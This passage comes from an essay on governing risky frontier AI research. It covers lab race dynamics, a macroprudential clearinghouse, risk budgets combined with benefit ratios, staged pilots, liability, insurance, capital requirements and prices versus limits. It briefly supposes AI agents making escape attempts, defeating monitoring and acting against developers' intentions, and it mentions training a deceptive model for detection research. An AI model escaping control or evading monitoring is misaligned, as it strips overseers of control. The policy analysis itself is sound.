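If the three followed a common rule that maximized their joint value, they would accept another month of delay whenever it reduced H by at least 0.0025, which is the monthly cost of waiting. A laboratory deciding alone controls only its own third of the hazard but pays the full cost of its delay, so it would need the equivalent of a reduction three times as large. It would also fear losing the lead, which adds another 0.075. Its requirement is therefore

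3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 ≈ 0.083,

or 33 times as much as under the common rule.

| Arrangement | Length of transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

If only one laboratory slowed to the pace of the common rule without a deadline, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three laboratories. This supports a shared budget over separate voluntary limits. The White House Accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it leaves each company with as much reason to race as before.

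These results also depend on the AI Futures Project's numbers. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at full speed, so the model can't show that real companies would. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule without a deadline would reduce it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain. The common rule is also based only on the laboratories' own losses. A regulator who counted everyone else's losses too would want the laboratories to go even slower.

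A national limit can also increase worldwide risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind, gets most of its early progress from the leader's discoveries and does safety research half as productively. In this scenario, a monthly ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the total for both countries, because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when the rival can catch up and have a highly capable model too. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly.

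### Oversight of the whole AI industry

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators paid more attention to macroprudential risk, the danger that many banks will get into trouble together. A 2026 proposal, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would apply this approach to the AI systems that companies use internally for research and testing. It argues that reviewing models one at a time can miss similar risks building up across the industry, and that finding a risk doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

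Under the proposed system, companies would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to groups of specialists who could defend against each threat. For example, if five companies each reported a minor escape attempt by their agents, each might think its own case was not serious, but the clearinghouse could see a common flaw.

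The other part would work like capital requirements. Regulators would track the hours experts had spent trying to break each company's systems, a score for how robustly its models were aligned, and its "Effective Compute-at-Risk". Faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Officials would not have to negotiate the response during an emergency, because everyone would know it in advance.

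The clearinghouse is the more convincing part, because it would give regulators information that no single company has. The automatic safeguards would depend on proxies that companies could game, for example by adding hours of easy tests. They would also apply to one company at a time, so the total risk could keep growing even if every company met its requirements, unless the regulator tightened them as more companies joined or as their systems came to share the same weaknesses.

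## Combining a tail limit with a ranking by ratio

A board can use both rules. It can refuse every project above a tail limit, rank the rest by their ratio of expected benefit to expected loss, and approve them in that order until a risk budget runs out. Benefits then help determine which projects get a share of the budget, but they can't exempt a project from the limit.

Suppose the board sets a budget of 0.002 a year for the total chance of catastrophe and refuses any single project above 0.0015. The limit per project is three times the earlier cap of 0.0005, but the budget now limits the total. The board rejects Project B, which is at 0.01. Project A ranks first with a ratio of 1,000, followed by C with 20 and D with 5. Together they use 0.0011 of the 0.002 budget, so all three go ahead. The last column of the table shows what the board would decide if it learned that C's probability was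 0.003, three times the estimate.

| Project | Ratio of at least 10 | Cap of 0.0005 | Combined rule | Combined rule with C at 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretability tool | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| B: new training method | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| C: automated research agents | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| D: study of a dangerous capability | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve |
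| Total expected benefit | 2,210 | 15 | 215 | 15 |
| Total chance of catastrophe | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

Neither of the earlier rules allowed this set of projects, though a cap of 0.0015 alone would have, because these projects don't use the whole budget. The ranking matters when more projects compete for the budget. Suppose a second company proposes research agents with an expected benefit of 150 and a 0.0012 chance of catastrophe, which gives a ratio of 12.5. This project would pass a cap of 0.0015 and a ratio threshold of 10. Under the combined rule, the board would refuse it, because Project C ranks higher and the two together would exceed the budget. The board also needs a minimum ratio of at least 1, or a pointless project could use up the remaining budget.

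If nobody discovers the mistake about Project C, the board approves A, C and D at a true risk of 0.0031, more than 50 percent over the budget. If estimates are typically off by a factor of ten, a project with a true risk of 0.003 would pass the limit of 0.0015 about 38 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the cap of 0.0005. With the looser limit, the board gains the benefits of Project C but is more exposed to bad estimates.

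### A ratio threshold that rises with the risk

As in the nuclear industry, British rules for sites that hold dangerous chemicals set an upper limit on risk and, below that limit, require any safety measure that doesn't cost grossly more than it is worth. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, told inspectors how to judge whether an operator had done enough. The operator had to list what more it could do to reduce the risk and explain why it hadn't done so.

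The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, so a measure that would prevent 0.1 expected deaths was worth £165,000. Operators had to be prepared to spend at least that much on it, and more where the existing risk was higher. If the £165,000 were multiplied by 10, the highest multiplier suggested, they would have had to spend up to £1.65 million on the same measure. HSE conceded that it was unclear how the multiplier should rise with the risk.

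A research board could require a ratio of at least 1 for any project with a chance of catastrophe up to 0.0001, and raise the requirement in proportion to the probability above that. Projects A and D would then need a ratio of 1, C would need 10 and B would need 100. The board would again approve A, C and D. Expected loss also rises with the probability, so the benefit required rises with the square of the probability, from 100 units for C to 10,000 for B.

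This avoids a sharp cutoff, since a slightly riskier project needs only a somewhat larger benefit. But the applicants for Project B could get it approved by raising their estimate of the benefit fivefold. They could also divide the project into ten parts, each with a probability of 0.001 and a ratio of 20, and every part would pass. The board would therefore still need an upper limit and a budget.

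### Exemptions for safety research

Project E, which trains a deceptive model so that researchers can learn to detect deception, would rank last with a ratio of 3 and narrowly fail to fit within the budget. A board might be tempted to exempt such work. AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its proposed restriction on using new models for AI research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

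The group prefers not to classify the research that companies do with the computing power they must spend on safety. Because the results would be published, a company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. The share would start at about 5 percent of computing power, so it wouldn't matter much if all of it went to capability research. The regulator would raise the share once the work was producing more safety than capability. Too much openness, however, might lead companies to keep their best models and code out of the experiments to avoid leaking them.

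A board could likewise reserve 5 percent of its risk budget, or 0.0001, for safety research and leave that research out of the ranking. This is exactly enough for Project D, and the total would stay within the budget even if an applicant had mislabeled a project as safety research. But publishing Project D's findings might help someone make a biological weapon. AI Futures Project would let outside auditors approve redactions, but the auditors would then have to make the judgments that publication was meant to replace.

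*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason for a small reserve. In its model, a regulator loses little by fixing the share of computing power for safety before anyone knows how productive safety research is, unless the safety work also advances capability. Much real safety work does, so it is safer to start with a share that would do little harm if it proved wrong.

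### Approving a project in stages

Project B fails the combined rule partly because nobody knows whether its training method is sound. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the method has a flaw, and a 10 percent chance that a full training run with the flaw ends in catastrophe, which gives the stated risk of 0.01. A small pilot would carry a risk of 0.0002 and have a 90 percent chance of revealing the flaw if there is one. The company would do the full run only if the pilot found no flaw.

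The chance that there is a flaw, the pilot misses it and the full run ends in catastrophe is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Adding the pilot's own risk gives 0.0012, which is under the limit of 0.0015. The expected benefit falls only to 1,820, because the pilot has a 91 percent chance of finding nothing. Project B's ratio rises from 20 to about 150, so it would now rank ahead of Project C, leaving too little of the budget for C.

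All of this depends on how often the pilot reveals the flaw. If it did so only half the time, the total risk would be 0.0052 and the board would have to refuse. To show with 95 percent confidence that the pilot catches at least 90 percent of flaws, the team could plant 29 flaws and would have to find them all. Even then, a natural flaw might be harder to find than a planted one, or might appear only in a larger model. The board also has to count both stages against the limit from the start, or a company could divide a dangerous project into many acceptable steps.

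*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a staged system of this kind for businesses that want to use AI. A company decides what an AI system may do in a pilot, whether the pilot is worth its cost, and later whether to expand it. Expansion must pass a risk test and a separate value test, and no projected value can offset a failed risk test. Where the company's policy calls for a numerical check, the risk test includes a cap on expected loss rather than on tail losses.

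In one invented example, a company uses AI to issue refunds and will accept an expected loss of $300,000 a year. One refund in a hundred is unsafe and would cost $200. At 300 refunds a day, the expected loss is $219,000 a year even without safeguards, so a pilot of that size passes. At the planned 1,644 a day, the expected loss without safeguards is $1.2 million. To stay within its limit, the company would have to stop 75 percent of the unsafe refunds, but its reviewers can check only enough refunds to stop 31 percent. A successful pilot therefore doesn't show that the safeguards are adequate for expansion.

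The most profitable design uses automated checks and would earn about $2 million a year, but its expected loss of $333,000 exceeds the limit. Capping it at 1,400 refunds a day reduces the expected loss to $284,000, and the company would still earn $1.7 million. A strict limit can thus lead applicants to look for a smaller version of a project instead of a better argument for the large one.

Under Srivastava's method, a company that wants to give an AI system more authority also can't count evidence from a more restricted setting. For example, good results with a person approving each refund don't count toward letting the system act alone. A system too risky for a live pilot may still run in "shadow" mode, where it makes decisions that nobody carries out. A company shouldn't pay for a pilot to support an expansion that would fail the risk test regardless of the pilot's results.

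These rules would suit Project C, whose agents could start with little authority and gain more as evidence came in. But the framework has only been through software tests and invented cases, and Srivastava says its thresholds still need testing in real organizations. A mistaken refund is also a loss that a company can survive and learn from.

### Liability, insurance and capital

A government could make companies pay for the risk of dangerous projects instead of refusing them. The simplest way is to make companies liable for any harm they cause. This fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this situation. A company with $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm can expect to pay only $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm.

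Compulsory insurance can help. In Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, the same person must buy $500,000 of cover at a fair premium of $5,000. If the insurer can see what precautions the person takes, reducing the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points lowers the premium by $500. Without insurance, the same reduction would save the person only $100 in expected liability. If the insurer can't see the precautions, insurance usually makes people less careful, because someone else will pay. Requiring a minimum level of assets may then be better, although this shuts out poorer people whose activity would have been worthwhile.

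An insurer of Project C would therefore need to inspect the company's monitoring and containment closely, and would find the risk as hard to estimate as the board does. No insurer could pay for the worst outcomes.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making rival AI companies pay any damages the responsible company can't. Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The companies would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. To stop a company from relying on its rivals' money, the law could require it to exhaust its own funds first.

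If five companies were each worth 500 units, they could together pay 2,500 units, only a quarter of the 10,000 lost in a catastrophe. Computing power and revenue are also poor measures of danger, since a careful company may have as much of both as a careless one.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even an enormous catastrophe may not deter companies in a race. If a disaster would hurt the winner and the loser equally, its size doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Tan would make the leader deposit money before releasing an advanced system. The leader would lose the deposit if it released the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. A penalty that depended on human extinction would be useless because nobody would be left to collect it.

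In Tan's model of two competitors, the deposit has to be twice the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage haste and that the idea works best for disasters people could survive. The deposit resembles a fine for breaking a rule more than a price on risk. Someone still has to decide what qualifies for a certificate.

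A regulator could also require AI companies to hold capital, as banks do, in proportion to the measured risk that their systems will act against their developers' intentions. If the requirement equaled a project's 97.5 percent expected shortfall (ES), Project C would need 400 units of capital and Project B would need 4,000. If holding capital cost 5 percent a year, a one-year project would cost the company 20 units for C and 200 for B, twice the expected loss in each case. The requirement would then work like a ratio rule with a threshold of 2, and a company that received the full benefits would want to run both projects. A company worth 500 units might be unable to raise the capital for Project B, but a richer company could run it with the same danger to everyone else.

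A tax on risky research would have some of the same effects. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that taxes could also pay for regulators and compensate people who bear the costs of AI. They warn that the harms are hard to measure and that companies might move the taxed activity elsewhere.

### When a limit works better than a price

If a regulator knew exactly what safety would cost and how much good it would do, it could get the same result from a limit or a price. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains which is better when the regulator is unsure. Suppose safety turns out to be more expensive than expected. Companies that have to meet a limit will still meet it, perhaps at great expense. Companies that pay a tax on the remaining risk will buy less safety and pay more tax. The advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

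Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of a little more safety. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as companies become safer. B″ is how quickly the benefit of a little more safety changes, and it is negative because that benefit falls. If C″ is 1 and B″ is −4, Δ is −1.5σ² and a limit is better. If B″ is −0.5, Δ is 0.25σ² and a price is better. A limit is therefore preferable when harm rises more and more sharply as safety falls short. In Weitzman's example, a rescue needs a certain number of aircraft, and it would be reckless to offer a price per flight and hope that enough aircraft came.

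Weitzman's argument doesn't show that catastrophic risks always call for a limit. Expected loss rises in a straight line with probability, so each additional 0.001 chance of catastrophe adds the same 10 units of expected loss. B″ is then zero, which favors a price on the probability, if anyone could measure it and collect the payment. The argument better supports limits on what produces the danger, such as a model's capability or the number of agents running, if the risk jumps beyond some point. That could happen when agents become able to defeat the monitoring.

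Two other parts of the analysis favor limits for AI. A price is less attractive if safety is most expensive when it is most needed, as it may be for the most capable models. Prices work best with many independent producers, because those that can reduce risk cheaply will do more of it. But only a few companies build frontier models, and they use similar methods.

Weitzman's comparison assumes that companies can pay the price. Haldane, a Bank of England official, applied the theory to banks after the financial crisis in *The $100 Billion Question* (2010). The direct cost of the American bailout was about $100 billion. If such a crisis happened every 20 years, banks could repay that with a levy of less than $5 billion a year. But the world lost output worth between $60 trillion and $200 trillion, and a levy to recover it would have exceeded $1.5 trillion a year. The largest global banks were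 worth only about $1.2 trillion altogether. Haldane acknowledged that banks weren't responsible for all of the loss.

Liability has a similar ceiling, since raising the damages for a catastrophe from 10,000 units to 100,000 would give a company worth 500 units no further reason to be careful. A charge paid in advance is easier to afford because it covers only the expected loss, which is 10 units for Project C and 100 for Project B. But if the regulator valued the catastrophe at 100,000 units, the charge for Project B would be 1,000, twice what the company is worth. The full charge would then be equivalent to a ban, and any charge the company could pay would be less than the expected loss.

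### Objections to combining the rules

A combined rule needs estimates of both benefit and risk, so applicants have two sets of numbers to distort. Understating the risk helps them in three ways. If the applicants for Project C halved their risk estimate, the project would be further below the limit, its ratio would double and it would use half as much of the budget. Overstating benefits does less damage than under the ratio rule, because it can't get a project past the limit. At worst, it leads the board to use up its whole budget on projects that achieve little.

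The board also has more decisions to make, and each is a chance to favor someone. It has to choose a limit, a budget, a minimum ratio and a reserve for safety research, and decide which applications to compare with one another. A company that loses its place to a rival with a slightly higher ratio has good reason to doubt that the estimates were precise enough to rank one above the other.

The limit or the ranking may also be unnecessary. With a limit of 0.00005, only Project A is eligible, so there is nothing to rank. A limit above 0.002 has no effect, because any project it would exclude is already too large for the budget. Both parts matter only if the limit falls within a fairly narrow range, and estimates of AI risk can differ by far more than the width of that range. The board could still keep a limit that seldom excludes a project, since it would show applicants in advance which proposals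 aren't worth preparing.

### Setting the limit and proving that a project meets it

A company shouldn't set the limit for its own research, and so far companies haven't proposed such limits in any detail. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposed framework for federal legislation and found it much more specific about overriding state laws than about thresholds, methods of measurement or who would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to work out most of those details.

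A legislature would be the best body to set the limit and the total budget, because both determine how much danger the public has to accept. An agency could then rank the projects, using risk estimates from assessors whom the applicants neither choose nor pay. Separating these jobs would make it harder for the agency to loosen the limit for a project it liked.

The applicant should have to prove that a project is under the limit, because an AI company knows far more about its systems than the regulator does and can run the experiments that would settle a doubt. British safety law already puts the burden of proof on employers. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 court ruling under which an employer who leaves out a precaution must prove that it would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

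This burden can become impossible to meet if the board demands near certainty, since no new method has a long safety record. HSE asked for more thorough analysis the closer a risk was to the upper limit. Similarly, a board could accept a short argument for Project A and require independent tests of the containment for Project C. Srivastava's framework has a useful provision for when the evidence is too weak to decide. The applicant can't expand the project, but can continue an existing pilot within its limits and come back with better evidence.
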